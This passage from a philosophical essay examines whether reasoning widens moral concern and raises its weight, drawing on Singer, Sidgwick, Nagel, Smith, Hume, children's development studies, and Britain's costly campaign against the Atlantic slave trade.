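| She spreads the old total evenly | 0.05 | 0.05 | 200 |
| Kin fall to the level of strangers | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every row after the first is equally consistent. The second is the only one in which Ann raises strangers to the weight her relatives already had, and her *w* there is still 0.2. In the rows below it, her *w* falls because she treats everyone equally by caring less about the people she used to favour. Counting everyone at 0.6 would be just as consistent, but comparing strangers with her relatives gives her no reason to go above the 0.2 her relatives started with.

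The bottom row has a historical example. In the 1960s the city of Jackson, Mississippi, closed its public swimming pools rather than let Black and white residents swim together. The US Supreme Court upheld the closure in 1971 by five votes to four, partly because the city had shut the pools to everyone.

People can also relieve the discomfort of inconsistency without changing whom they care about. Singer draws on the psychologist Leon Festinger, who held that sensing an inconsistency drives people to reduce it, much as hunger drives them to eat. But Singer grants that they can reduce it by adopting an implausible belief that reconciles the conflict, or by losing interest in the subject. The woman who eats pork may decide that pigs hardly feel anything, or stop thinking about where bacon comes from.

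The Chinese philosopher Mengzi knew this second method in the fourth century BCE. King Xuan of Qi had spared a frightened ox on its way to sacrifice and ordered his men to use a sheep instead. Mengzi pointed out that the sheep was just as innocent, but the king had seen only the ox. Mengzi said that a gentleman who has heard animals cry out cannot bear to eat their flesh, so such a man keeps away from the kitchen.

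### Why people level up

Even so, when people extend their concern, they seem to raise the standing of newcomers more often than they lower that of people already included. Singer tells how France once confiscated foreigners' property when they died. France could have treated everyone alike by confiscating French estates too, but the revolutionary National Assembly abolished the practice in 1790 as contrary to human brotherhood. The Code Napoléon soon limited the change to foreigners whose own countries gave the French the same right, and France dropped that limit in 1819.

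One explanation is that people hold firmly to the case they start from. Ann did not deduce her love for her brother from a principle about relatives, so hearing that strangers resemble him gives her little reason to love him less. She may never have thought about her indifference to strangers, so it is easier to change.

The philosopher William Godwin found that such attachments are hard to argue away. In his *Enquiry Concerning Political Justice* (1793), he imagined a fire in which there is time to save either Archbishop Fénelon, whose books will benefit thousands, or the archbishop's valet, who happens to be your father. Godwin said to save Fénelon, and asked what magic there was in the word "my". After the cleric Samuel Parr denounced the book's doctrines a few years later, Godwin conceded that we would hardly blame a son for saving his father, though he still thought it better to save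 Fénelon.

But an attachment can keep concern from falling only if it is strong. A man who is mildly fond of the robins in his garden could easily stop caring about them if he became convinced that they are no different from pigeons.

Social pressure can also favour levelling up. Singer quotes Gunnar Myrdal's *An American Dilemma* (1944), a study of race in the United States, which observes that one side or the other in a moral argument regularly appeals to values that concern all human beings, because everyone shares them and they have the most prestige. Open discussion also exposes conflicts that people would rather leave alone. Those who already benefit from concern take part in these discussions and would lose if everyone sank to the bottom, which probably explains why nobody proposed to confiscate French estates. But the pressure mainly affects what people say. Singer admits that someone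 could argue impartially in public and pursue his own interests in private without contradicting himself, though he thinks most people would find living hypocritically uncomfortable. Pigs also take no part in the discussion and must rely on human advocates.

Compassion itself may account for much of the widening. If the woman with the dog is disposed to feel for anything that suffers, learning how pigs live may move her directly, and the comparison with her dog only drew her attention to them. Her concern for pigs is then only as strong as her compassion for them, which could be much weaker than her compassion for dogs, just as sympathy in Hume's account grows fainter with distance. In Ann's case this might leave relatives at 0.2 and strangers at 0.05, which isn't consistent but is probably close to how most people live. Widening of this kind also requires compassion for a general class,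 such as anything that suffers. Someone who cares only about particular individuals may feel nothing new on learning that others resemble them.

### Rival explanations and Wright's suspicion

The widening may owe less to reasoning than Singer thinks. The Finnish philosopher Edward Westermarck attributed it to altruistic feelings that spread as communities grew from villages into nations. Beliefnet's *Let the Good Times Roll* (2000) credits mainly self-interest and technology. Business travel and online chat give people friends across the ocean, and television makes it harder to caricature foreigners as monsters. This partly fits Singer's account, because step 3 requires knowing that foreigners have much the same hopes and fears, and television can show people this.

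Singer accepts that growing communities played a part, but offers two arguments that reasoning did too. First, very similar rules about treating others as one would wish to be treated appear in Jewish and Christian teaching, in Confucius and in the Indian epic the *Mahabharata*. He thinks this would be puzzling if ethics came only from evolved feelings for kin and allies. Second, evolution should have eliminated broad benevolence toward strangers who never repay it. Reasoning is too useful to be eliminated, so wider concern could survive as its by-product. This second argument works only if the ability to reason well brings a motive to act on the reasons for wider concern, and Singer himself observes that some swindlers reason brilliantly.

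In *The Moral Animal* (1994), the journalist Robert Wright wrote that the most cynical reason why so many sages urged wider concern is that "a large compass expands the power of the sages doing the urging". A preacher whose message is for one clan can lead only that clan. Wright's suspicion weakens Singer's first argument, since ambitious preachers in different countries would arrive at similar rules whether or not reason had led them there.

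But it explains why sages preached better than it explains why anyone listened. A preacher gains power from a message only if people find it convincing, and they may do so for the reasons Singer describes. Insincere arguments can also have lasting effects. The warrior's argument will still apply when she is too old to earn her extra nuts. Singer makes a similar point about Karl Marx, who thought that each new ruling class has to present its own interest as everyone's. Marx regarded this as a disguise, but he also noted that each class came to power on a broader basis than the last.

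### Children who start with a wide circle

Singer also drew on the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, who held that children progress from self-interest through group loyalty to principles independent of both, and that they need certain reasoning skills to do so. Singer called this "an interesting speculation rather than an established fact".

*When development constricts our moral circle* (Marshall, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that children's moral concern sometimes narrows as they get older. In one experiment, children aged five to ten in five countries heard about a child who had fallen or was hungry while a parent, a friend or a stranger stood by. The younger children in every country thought that all the bystanders had a duty to help. Older children in Germany and the United States thought that only parents did. In India and Japan, older children generally kept the wider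 view, and in Uganda they were even more likely than younger ones to say that friends and strangers must help.

The pattern is similar for physical distance and species. Younger American children were more likely than older ones to say that a bystander had to help, whether near or far away. The younger children tended to mention how badly hurt or sad the person was, while the older ones tended to say that people can choose what to do. In another study, American five- to nine-year-olds tended to say they would save two dogs over one person, while adults chose one person over a hundred dogs. Later studies found the same difference in Poland and Spain.

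These results count against the idea that each person starts with a narrow circle and has to reason their way out of it. They don't show that reasoning fails to widen concern, a question Marshall and colleagues leave open. Ten-year-olds differ from five-year-olds in much besides their ability to reason. They may have absorbed adult norms about independence or about putting humans first, which would fit the differences between countries. They may also have realised that helping means giving something up, and that helping one person can mean not helping another. If so, thinking may have helped narrow their circle. A child who says that people can choose has found a reason not to extend the duty, and consistency alone can't settle whether that reason is good, because the answer depends on other premises.

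The children were also mostly judging what somebody else ought to do, without having to give anything up themselves. Some studies of children's behaviour find that they become choosier about whom they help as they grow, but others find that they donate more of their stickers to strangers and give up more of their own to correct unfair shares. Compared with a five-year-old, a ten-year-old may therefore believe that fewer people have a duty to help a stranger, yet still give a stranger more stickers.

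## Whether reasoning can raise concern above self-interest

Comparing strangers with her relatives gave Ann no reason to count anyone above 0.2. But she already counts one person at 1, and that is herself. If strangers don't differ from her in any way that matters, consistency could take them much higher:

1. Ann may count one person's good for more than another's only if there is a relevant difference between them. Otherwise the distinction is arbitrary and she ought to drop it.
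2. The line between herself and everyone else is arbitrary.
3. She therefore ought to count everyone else's good as much as her own.

If Ann followed this reasoning fully, her *w* would be 1, and she would give up 99 units of her own good to bring a stranger 100. Her *w* would also be 1 if she levelled down, counting her own good at only 0.2, the same as everyone else's, because *w* compares others' good with her own. She might then give away her coat, but mainly because she cared less about being cold.

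The argument applies only to people who put themselves first. A composer who has wrecked his health and his marriage for a symphony isn't favouring his own good, so learning that he is one person among many gives him no reason to put the symphony second.

### How an egoist can escape

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick used this argument in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), but he also explained how an egoist could escape it. The egoist can agree to reject arbitrary distinctions, because his rule is that everyone ought to pursue their own good, and it makes no exception for him. That rule is as general as the patriot's rule that everyone ought to put their own country first.

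The argument therefore depends on whether the line between oneself and others is arbitrary. Sidgwick thought one could refute an egoist only if he claimed that his happiness is good from the point of view of the universe, perhaps because nature designed him to seek it. One could then answer that anyone else's equal happiness must be just as good from that point of view. But if the egoist says only that he ought to aim at his own happiness, he hasn't accepted the premise this answer needs, and one can only show him that treating people well would make him happier.

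Sidgwick took this seriously. He thought the distinction between one individual and another is "real and fundamental", and that each of us is concerned with our own existence in an important sense in which we are not concerned with anyone else's. If Ann and a stranger both have toothache, only one of the toothaches hurts Ann. That seems more likely to be a relevant difference than skin colour, though it doesn't settle whose treatment she should pay for.

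John Stuart Mill had tried to argue more directly from self-interest to the general good. He wrote that each person's happiness is a good to that person, so the general happiness is a good to all people together. Sidgwick replied that if each person wants a different part of the general happiness, it doesn't follow that anyone wants the whole.

G. E. Moore, who had studied under Sidgwick, thought the egoist was confused. In *Hedonism*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), he called it absurd to conclude that egoism is rational. Moore argued that a pleasure can be mine, in that I am the one who has it, but its goodness can't be mine alone. If it is good that I have it, everyone has a reason to want me to have it. An egoist can answer that he never called his pleasure good in that sense. He said that he has a reason to pursue his pleasure and that you have a reason to pursue yours.

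Sidgwick also asked why anyone should care more about their own future feelings than about other people's feelings. This question is more awkward for egoists, because they usually advise people to give up a pleasure now for a greater one later. It is hardest to answer for anyone who agrees with Hume that the self is only a series of connected experiences, since it is then unclear why one part of the series should make sacrifices for another. Derek Parfit later developed the comparison, arguing that an egoist who says it doesn't matter *when* a pain occurs has to explain why it matters *who* feels it. The egoist can reply that the later pain will still be his, and Parfit himself came to think that the argument had some force but was not decisive.

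### Nagel's defence

Thomas Nagel used the same comparison in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) to argue that other people's interests directly give us reasons to act. Someone who will need to speak Italian in six weeks has a reason to start learning now, even if she feels no desire to. Nagel thought she can act on this reason because she sees the present as one time among others, all equally real. Similarly, he thought a person can act for others because she sees herself as one person among others who are equally real.

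Nagel illustrated this with an ordinary question: how would you like it if someone did that to you? If a man on a train is standing on your foot, you resent it as well as dislike it, because you think your pain gives him a reason to move. Presumably you think he has this reason because someone is in pain, not because the foot is yours, and in that case you have the same reason when you are standing on his foot. Nagel argued that a person who denied this could not think about himself from outside, as just one of the passengers, and still see the reasons he sees from inside. He compared this condition to solipsism, the belief that only oneself is real.

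But an egoist can fully believe that other people are real. A chess player can see that her opponent has a good reason to take her bishop, and hope that he doesn't notice. She recognises his reason without sharing it. Likewise, an egoist whose foot hurts can want the man standing on it to move, and try to make him, without thinking that the pain gives that man a reason to move.

Nagel later gave up the claim that every reason is a reason for everyone. In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), he wrote that if he badly wants to climb Kilimanjaro, he has a reason to climb it, but his desire doesn't give other people a reason to want him at the top. He still held that pain gives everyone a reason to relieve it. This more moderate view would count against a *w* of 0 for anyone's pain, but it allows Ann to give some of her own projects more weight than other people's.

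Sidgwick found it equally hard to deny that it is reasonable to put the greater good of others before one's own smaller good and that it is irrational to sacrifice one's own happiness to anything else. He called this conflict the dualism of practical reason. It would disappear if duty and self-interest always coincided, for example because God rewarded the dutiful, but Sidgwick could not prove that they do. *The sanctions of utilitarianism*, a British Academy paper on the book's first edition, quotes his closing admission that the "Cosmos of Duty" is then reduced to chaos. On this view, Ann could reflect all her life on whether her *w* ought to be 0 or 1 and never find a reason that settled it.

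### Explaining egoism away

De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012) try to break the tie in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*. They start from the philosopher Sharon Street's argument that natural selection shaped our moral beliefs regardless of whether they were true. They think this casts much more doubt on some beliefs than on others. People who looked after themselves and their kin left more descendants, so we would probably feel justified in favouring ourselves whether or not we were. Selection would have worked against broad benevolence, as Singer had already argued in *The Expanding Circle*, so they conclude that we more likely came to believe in universal benevolence by reasoning. They therefore think the dualism should be settled in favour of impartiality.

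The philosopher Roger Crisp (2016), in *Rossian Pluralism, Egoism, and Pleasure*, answered that evolution explains egoism no better than it explains benevolence. Selection would work strongly against a pure egoist, who would let his children die if saving them brought him no benefit. It would favour something closer to the biologist J. B. S. Haldane's joke that he would not lay down his life for his brother, but would for two brothers or eight cousins. Replying in *Doing Our Best for Hedonistic Utilitarianism*, Singer and de Lazari-Radek (2016) granted that selection would not produce exact egoists. But they insisted that egoism and benevolence are still not on a par, because staying alive and well usually helps people pass on their genes, while making sacrifices for strangers usually doesn't.

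Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*, accepted their claims about evolution for the sake of argument and said that they would discredit more than egoism. Hardly any belief is easier to explain by natural selection than the belief that pain is bad. In Street's example, a creature that enjoyed the feeling of its bones breaking would be unlikely to leave many descendants. If an evolutionary origin discredits a belief, we lose our grounds for thinking that pain is bad, and we can't use the instruction to count everyone's good equally because we no longer know what is good for anyone. But if we can defend the belief about pain despite its origin, an egoist may be able to defend his belief too.

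De Lazari-Radek and Singer had anticipated part of this. They said that if evolution discredits every theory of what is good for people, no theory gains an advantage over the rest. Kahane compared this to a cult leader's followers discovering that they were all brainwashed into admiring him. They should stop admiring him, and it would be odd to go back to arguing about which of his qualities made him so great.

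Crisp has since moved toward the other side. In *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason* (2025), which takes its title from the article it discusses, Crisp imagines visiting two planets. The rational beings on one will throw away something valuable for no reason. Those on the other are completely unselfish and give no special importance to which person they are. Crisp finds the first group's rationality more doubtful. That seems right, but it mainly shows that a *w* of 1 would be reasonable. An egoist could agree and still deny that a lower *w* is unreasonable.

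Singer and de Lazari-Radek call their evolutionary argument persuasive but not decisive. Even if it succeeded, it would weaken a view opposed to benevolence without making anyone feel more benevolent.

### Between egoism and impartiality

Parfit thought that self-interest and the good of others can both give us reasons, and that neither always outweighs the other, whereas Sidgwick saw a choice between two complete principles. Parfit imagined a shipwreck in which you can save either your own life or the life of a stranger who would live somewhat longer, and he thought you would have sufficient reason to save yourself. If you had 30 years left and the stranger had 35, you would save the stranger only if your *w* were above about 0.86.

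In *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982), Samuel Scheffler thought that a reasonable morality should allow some partiality, because people naturally care about their own lives and projects far more than an impartial ranking would warrant. He proposed an "agent-centred prerogative", which permits each of us to multiply our own interests by some factor, *M*, before comparing them with other people's. You may refuse to help if *M* times your loss is greater than the others' gain.

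In the formula, your *w* for anyone who counts fully must be at least 1/*M*. If *M* is 5, the minimum is 0.2 and Ann already treats her relatives acceptably; if *M* is 50, it is 0.02. Scheffler did not say how large *M* should be, and it is hard to see how consistency could determine it. If the man who pitied flood victims and gave nothing came to accept the prerogative, he would have to start giving wherever a small sacrifice did a lot of good, but he would have no duty to go beyond the minimum.

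Shelly Kagan objected in 1984 that the multiplier permits too much. If it allows me to keep $10,000 that would have saved a stranger's life, it also seems to allow me to kill a stranger to get $10,000, since my gain and the stranger's loss are the same in both cases. Ruling out the killing requires a separate prohibition on doing harm. A low weight is dangerous to others for the same reason. Someone who will give up little to help them will also give up little to avoid hurting them.

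These are all views about what Ann has reason to do. Singer and de Lazari-Radek suspect that readers side with Parfit about the shipwreck because they confuse what they have reason to do with what would move them to act. Philosophers call a consideration that counts in favour of an act a normative reason, and one that gets a person to act a motivating reason. Ann might become convinced that her *w* ought to be 1 and still act as though it were 0.2.

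### Smith's earthquake

Adam Smith, in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), described how much feeling and action can differ. He imagined an earthquake swallowing up China and everyone in it. A humane man in Europe would say how sorry he was, reflect on the uncertainty of human life, perhaps speculate about the effect on European trade, and then go back to his business or his pleasure. If he expected to lose his little finger the next day, he would not sleep that night. But he would "snore with the most profound security" over the ruin of a hundred million people, as long as he had never seen them.

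Smith then asked whether the same man would sacrifice the hundred million to save his finger, and answered that the world had never produced a villain capable of it. He credited reason, principle and conscience, because he thought benevolence was only a "feeble spark", too weak to resist strong self-love. When other people's happiness depends on what we do, we look at ourselves as an impartial spectator would and see that each of us is only "one of the multitude". We would be ashamed to put ourselves first when it would do others so much harm, because we love what is honourable and care about the dignity of our characters. Smith wrote, in a line quoted in AdamSmithWorks' *TMS Reading Guide*, that people naturally want "not only to be loved, but to be lovely", meaning worthy of love.

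The man has therefore accepted something close to the arbitrariness argument, and it has changed what he does. But if Smith is right, he spares the Chinese because he could not respect himself otherwise, and he has no more compassion for them than he had when he slept soundly after the earthquake.

Smith may have dismissed benevolence too quickly. If the man's concern for strangers adds up across people, a minute amount for each would be enough to make him sacrifice his finger to save a hundred million of them. Suppose that a life is worth a thousand fingers. He would make the sacrifice if each stranger's good counted with him for more than one hundred-billionth as much as his own. The best evidence that his concern doesn't add up is that he sleeps soundly after hearing of the earthquake. But he could do nothing about the earthquake, whereas he can decide whether to sacrifice his finger.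 Someone may also feel very little about distant people and still be firmly disposed not to harm them.

The two motives are hard to tell apart, even in oneself. Sidgwick thought he could distinguish a sense that egoism is ignoble from the discomfort of choosing his own pleasure at other people's expense, but he could not tell how much force the first would have without the second. He supposed that the mixture varies greatly from person to person.

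One way to separate compassion from the desire for approval is to look at situations where cruelty brings no shame. Smith observed that when two nations are at war, each citizen wants the approval of his fellow citizens and hardly cares what the enemy thinks of him, so people break the rules of justice toward foreigners without much dishonour. If compassion were the main reason people followed these rules, it should have protected the foreigners better.

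### Weak benevolence and powerless creatures

Smith's friend Hume had already discussed weak benevolence in his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He declined to argue about whether self-love or benevolence is stronger in human nature, and asked his readers to grant only that we have some benevolence, "some particle of the dove" mixed in with the wolf and the serpent. Even if it were too weak to move a finger, he wrote, it must still produce a "cool preference" for what is useful to mankind over what is harmful, where everything else is equal.

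Earlier in the book, he had pointed out that nobody out walking would tread on a stranger's gouty toes as willingly as on the pavement. Stepping around the toes requires no sacrifice, so any *w* above 0 is enough, as long as the stranger is within the walker's scope. But if the only way around led through a deep puddle, a walker with very weak benevolence would tread on the toes. Walkers who never met a puddle would behave equally well whether their *w* was 0.5 or a millionth.

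Hume also imagined a rational species living among us that was so much weaker in body and mind that it could never resist us or make us feel its resentment. He thought the laws of humanity would bind us to treat these creatures gently, but that we would owe them no justice, they could own no property, and only our compassion and kindness would restrain us. In his theory, people keep rules of justice because everyone gains from them, and we would gain nothing by keeping them with creatures who could not hurt us.

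Hume thought that this was plainly the position of animals. He added that Europeans had been tempted to see themselves as similarly superior to the Indians, and had thrown off all restraints of justice "and even of humanity" in dealing with them. So by his own account, compassion had not protected some of the people who had little else to rely on. Gentle treatment in Hume's sense might end once somebody wanted the creatures' land.

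Smith's conscience has an advantage over Humean justice here. The hundred million in his example could not have retaliated either, and the man spared them anyway. A motive such as self-respect doesn't depend on what the powerless can do in return, so it can protect them if the person would think less of himself for harming them.

### How reflection could add weight

Suppose a man has weak but real compassion for strangers, and after some years of reflection he gives up much more for them than he used to. His compassion may have become stronger, but several other changes could produce the same behaviour.

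He may have come to identify with his compassion, so that he regards it as part of who he is and his laziness as an obstacle to it. But identifying with a desire does not by itself make it stronger. Harry Frankfurt, who wrote the best-known account of identification in 1971, described an unwilling addict who sides wholly with his desire to stay off the drug and takes it anyway. Identifying with his compassion can still lead the lazy man to set up a monthly payment to a relief fund, so that his reluctance next month matters less. His commitment to acting compassionately grows first. His compassion may grow later through practice, much as Aristotle thought that people become just by doing just acts.

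Reflection can also weaken the self-interest that competes with concern for others. Parfit wrote that he had felt imprisoned in himself while he believed that personal identity was a deep further fact, beyond the connections between his experiences. When he stopped believing it, "the walls of my glass tunnel disappeared" and the difference between his life and other lives seemed smaller. If Ann's own good came to count for half as much with her, and her concern for her relatives stayed the same, her *w* would rise from 0.2 to 0.4. She would give up twice as much for them without caring about them any more. Her compassion would be no more likely to outweigh a different motive, such as an ambition to finish a symphony.

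This route is also unreliable. Crisp points out that an egoist could accept Parfit's view of the self and still want his own series of experiences to go as well as possible. Someone who distrusts self-love because it evolved has much the same grounds for distrusting her love for her brother, and perhaps her pity for strangers. De Lazari-Radek and Singer try to protect the principle of universal benevolence from this kind of doubt, but believing the principle is different from feeling compassion.

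The man may instead have learned that more is at stake. Suppose he values a stranger's good a tenth as much as his own. If he learns that the medicine he is paying for brings a gain of 500 rather than 100, he will give up 50 instead of 10. He has become five times as generous, but his concern for the stranger is unchanged. His generosity will stop growing once he knows the facts, and it would shrink if he learned that the medicine did less than he had thought.

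In Smith's story, reflection brings in a second motive. Hume similarly wrote that the love of fame adds great force to moral sentiment, because people who want a good name keep reviewing their conduct as others would see it, and the best of them come to revere themselves as well as others. In 1785, Immanuel Kant described the extreme case of a kind man who loses all sympathy for others through grief. He goes on helping them purely from duty, and they may notice no difference.

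A sense of duty can also work against compassion. Jonathan Bennett discussed Huckleberry Finn, who helps his friend Jim escape from slavery and is tormented by the thought that he is robbing Jim's owner. When Huck thinks about what he ought to do, he decides to turn Jim in, but his sympathy stops him, and he concludes that he is wicked. Bennett compared him with the Nazi leader Heinrich Himmler, who admitted that mass killing was hard on his men and praised them for going through with it. In both cases moral thinking conflicted with sympathy, and it was better that Huck failed to live up to his principles.

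Conversation may also act on the sentiment itself. Hume thought that benevolent feelings are partly dormant in people who live alone. Ambition sets people against each other, but everyone can share in approving of kindness, so they talk about it often and keep one another's feelings active. He believed this is why benevolence often overcomes selfish passions, though these are perhaps stronger at first. The effect comes partly from reasoning together and partly from ordinary company.

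Self-interest can also give a person a reason to cultivate compassion. Sidgwick thought selfishness was one of the most flagrant mistakes about happiness, because self-absorbed people soon grow bored, and that most people would be happier if they developed more sympathy. But he was certain that duty and self-interest would still not coincide even if a person's sympathy were as "intensive and extensive" as almost anyone could make it. Duty may require a man to die for people he hardly knows. Stronger sympathy may even make that harder, since most of it goes to his wife and children, who would lose him.

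A person who cultivated sympathy only to make himself happy would have no reason to develop it further once it stopped making him happier, but he might not be able to stop there. A lonely man who starts visiting the sick for company may make plenty of friends within a year and still be unable to bring himself to give up the visits. His compassion has then gained weight, though probably more from the visiting than from the reasoning that started it.

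## Whether concern gained weight in history

A society's concern for others has gained weight if its members give up more for the same beings than they used to, at an unchanged price. Suppose a port collected £100 a year for shipwrecked foreign sailors in 1750 and £1,000 a year in 1850. The townspeople may have come to care more about the sailors relative to themselves, but other changes could produce the same figures:

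- The town may have helped only Protestants in 1750 and now helps everyone, so its scope has widened.
- Rescue may have become so much cheaper that people who used to think it hopeless are now willing to pay for it.
- The townspeople may be ten times as rich, so that £1,000 hurts them no more than £100 used to.
- Some of the sailors may have settled in the town, won the vote and made the council pay.

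A historian with good records could check for each of these. If concern had only widened in scope, the sum for each Protestant sailor would be the same as before. The historian could allow for a lower price by looking at rescues that were still expensive, and for wealth by looking at the share of income that people gave. If the sailors had simply gained power, the town would still neglect people who couldn't vote.

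In *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, the philosophers Buchanan and Powell say that moral motivation improves when people feel sympathy for suffering beings in general (roughly scope), and also when moral motives do more to decide how people behave (roughly weight). They don't count every improvement as moral progress in the full sense. In 212 the emperor Caracalla gave Roman citizenship to all free men in the empire. Some historians think he wanted more taxpayers and soldiers, in which case millions of people gained rights without anyone caring more about them. Europe's homicide rate has fallen about fiftyfold since 1450, and much of the early fall may have a similar explanation, since kings punished killers and trade gave people a reason to keep strangers alive.

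### Britain's campaign against the slave trade

The best candidate for a real gain in weight is Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade. British ships carried 52 percent of the slaves who crossed the Atlantic between 1791 and 1805, and British colonies grew 55 percent of the world's sugar. Parliament banned the trade to British subjects in 1807, and Britain then spent sixty years trying to stop everyone else. Kaufmann and Pape, in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), call this the most expensive international moral effort in modern history. They estimate that it cost about 5,000 British lives, mostly through disease, and about 1.8 percent of national income a year from 1808 to 1867. They reach the second figure by adding up several kinds of loss:

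| Loss to Britain | Percent of national income, yearly average |
|---|---|
| Naval, legal and diplomatic effort | 0.05 |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09 |
| Customs revenue | 0.08 |
| Higher sugar prices for consumers | 0.24 |
| Slave trade, including supplies to slave traders | 0.55 |
| Exports to West Africa | 0.17 |
| Exports to the British West Indies | 0.54 |
| Shipping of sugar | 0.23 |

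These items add up to 1.95 percent, but Kaufmann and Pape give a total of 1.78. The difference equals the item for exports to West Africa, so perhaps they left it out of the total to avoid counting the same lost sales twice. They list a result for each kind of loss but don't show how they calculated it. If they counted lost sales rather than lost income, the total is too high, because merchants who left the slave trade could still earn something by using their ships elsewhere.

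The first four items are easier to interpret, since taxpayers and shoppers bore them. They come to 0.46 percent of national income, still twice the 0.23 percent that rich countries gave between 1975 and 1996 in untied development aid, which the recipient need not spend on the donor's goods. But the comparison makes Britain look a little more generous than it was, because most of what it gave up was profit from a trade in which it had been doing the harm itself. It spent only 0.05 percent of its income on the navy, courts and diplomats that tried to stop other countries from taking part.

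Compensation for the owners was the largest payment. When Parliament voted in 1833 to free the slaves in British colonies, it gave their owners £20 million and the slaves nothing. The national debt was then £800 million, or about 225 percent of a year's national product, so the payment came to between 5 and 6 percent of a year's product. Spread over sixty years, that averages the 0.09 percent of national product per year shown in the table. Officials expected the payment to require a 4 percent rise in all taxes for ten years. Most abolitionists opposed it because they thought nobody could rightfully own a person, but upper-class members of Parliament were unwilling to set a precedent against property rights. Taxpayers sacrificed to free the slaves, but the size of the sacrifice depended partly on Parliament's concern for the owners.

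A fall in the economic cost of abolition does not explain the campaign. The historian Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that the sugar colonies were already in decline and Britain no longer needed what it gave up. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that Britain had damaged a thriving part of its own economy. Kaufmann and Pape side with Drescher. The British West Indies' share of Britain's overseas trade peaked at 21 percent between 1803 and 1807. In the 35 years after abolition, their sugar output fell by nearly a quarter, while output in competing slave economies more than tripled.

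Economic interest explains a little more of the later campaign. Once British planters could no longer import slaves, they wanted the navy to stop their rivals in Cuba and Brazil from doing so. But by the late 1830s, when Britain began pressing those countries hard, the planters had almost no political influence, and nearly everyone else in Britain would have gained from cheaper sugar.

Wider scope doesn't seem to explain when the campaign against the slave trade began. According to Kaufmann and Pape, most Britons had thought slavery immoral since at least the mid-eighteenth century, and a 1772 court decision freed any slave who reached British soil. Yet hardly anyone campaigned against the trade before the early 1780s. People may have condemned slavery in general without caring much about particular Africans, and the abolitionists' pamphlets later taught them what happened on the ships. Some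 of the change may therefore have been a rise in Africans' *g*, or a better estimate of how much Africans had to gain.

Britain was also growing richer, though in 1807 it was deep in debt and at war with Napoleon. The slaves had no votes, but they had some power. The revolution in Haiti frightened planters elsewhere. A revolt in Jamaica in 1831 helped the case for emancipation, partly because the British public was disgusted when planters' militias killed hundreds of Black people and burned Methodist and Baptist churches.

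Some people knowingly accepted a loss to oppose the slave trade. In 1789, 769 Sheffield cutlers petitioned against it although they expected to sell fewer knives in Africa if it ended. Thomas Clarkson, who collected much of the abolitionists' evidence, estimated that some 300,000 people gave up West Indian sugar in the early 1790s. The 390,000 petition signatures of 1791–92 are better evidence of the scope of concern than of its weight, because signing took almost no effort, while a family that drank its tea without sugar for a year gave something up.

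### Religion, reputation and votes

Reflection had convinced Britons that slavery was wrong, but Kaufmann and Pape don't think reflection made them willing to pay to end it. The core of the antislavery movement came from Protestant Dissenters, who belonged to churches outside the Church of England. They saw slavery as part of a corrupt order, along with the aristocracy and the established church, and many believed that God would punish the whole country for it. Britain's loss of its American colonies in 1783 looked like the start of that punishment. As late as 1851, the Unitarian Russell Lant Carpenter warned that "either we must endeavor to reform America, or America will corrupt us."

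Someone who gives up sugar to save himself from God's anger is protecting his own good, so his sacrifice isn't evidence about *w*. But campaigners choose arguments to persuade people who don't yet agree with them, so their sermons may exaggerate how much fear motivated the campaigners themselves. They also had to think the slave trade a terrible wrong to Africans before they could expect God to punish it. The Methodist leader John Wesley, whose followers became some of the movement's most reliable supporters, had argued in 1774 that slave-holding was contrary to natural justice. Many Dissenters probably used this kind of reasoning to decide what to oppose, but much of their motive to act came from religion, much as it comes from conscience for Adam Smith's man with the little finger.

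National reputation mattered too. In *Moral Capital* (2006), the historian Christopher Leslie Brown asks why dislike of slavery, already common, became a movement only in the 1780s. He points to the American war, during which Britons and colonists accused each other of hypocrisy about liberty. After losing, Britons could oppose the slave trade to show that they were still the true defenders of liberty, and religious reformers could use the cause to win respect for their other plans. In Brown's account, the moral belief came well before the movement, and people acted on it once it also served another purpose.

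Pride later helped keep the campaign going. In 1850 Parliament debated a motion to withdraw the naval squadron from West Africa, and members who wanted it to stay argued partly from national prestige. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) reports a study by Gwee and Tan of the votes on ending the patrols, which found that ideology, meaning principled opposition to the slave trade, was the main factor in support for them. This is evidence against commercial interest as the main explanation, but it doesn't separate compassion for Africans from religious duty or pride in Britain's mission, since all three would lead a member to vote the same way.

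The campaign also grew because people who already cared gained power. Dissenters in the three largest denominations made up only about 6 percent of adults in the mid-1830s, but after the Reform Act of 1832 extended the vote to more of the middle class, Dissenters were about 21 percent of the electorate. The gap between the two main parties was usually smaller than that, so neither could risk offending them. Kaufmann and Pape call it a "saintly logroll" when politicians who don't much care about a moral cause adopt it because they need its supporters. Britain could therefore sacrifice more in the 1830s than in the 1820s even if nobody's compassion had grown.

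The dispute over sugar duties gives some idea of how much the wider public would pay to keep out slave-grown sugar. Between 1835 and 1846, duties that favoured sugar from the free British colonies cost consumers £5 million to £5.5 million a year, probably a little over 1 percent of national income. In 1841 a government fell when it tried to end them. But sugar was a daily expense for poor families, and in 1846 Parliament began to equalise the duties. Cheap slave-grown sugar came in, planters in Cuba and Brazil wanted more workers, and by the late 1840s traders were taking more than 78,000 slaves a year from West Africa, almost as many as at the peak in the 1780s.

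Meanwhile Britain kept about thirty ships on patrol, up from fewer than ten before 1835, and in 1850 it sent warships into Brazilian harbours to burn slave ships. *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* treats the campaign's heroic reputation as partly a myth and concludes that liberals should use force sparingly. The British public had kept up the patrols, which cost it very little, but had withdrawn the expensive sugar protection.

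A minority of Britons seem to have given their concern for slaves a great deal of weight, and the rest of the country accepted real losses for decades. This is the best evidence from any of the cases that concern gained weight. But the reasoning that condemned slavery had existed for a generation before many people would accept losses to end it, and by then they also had other motives.

### Foreign aid

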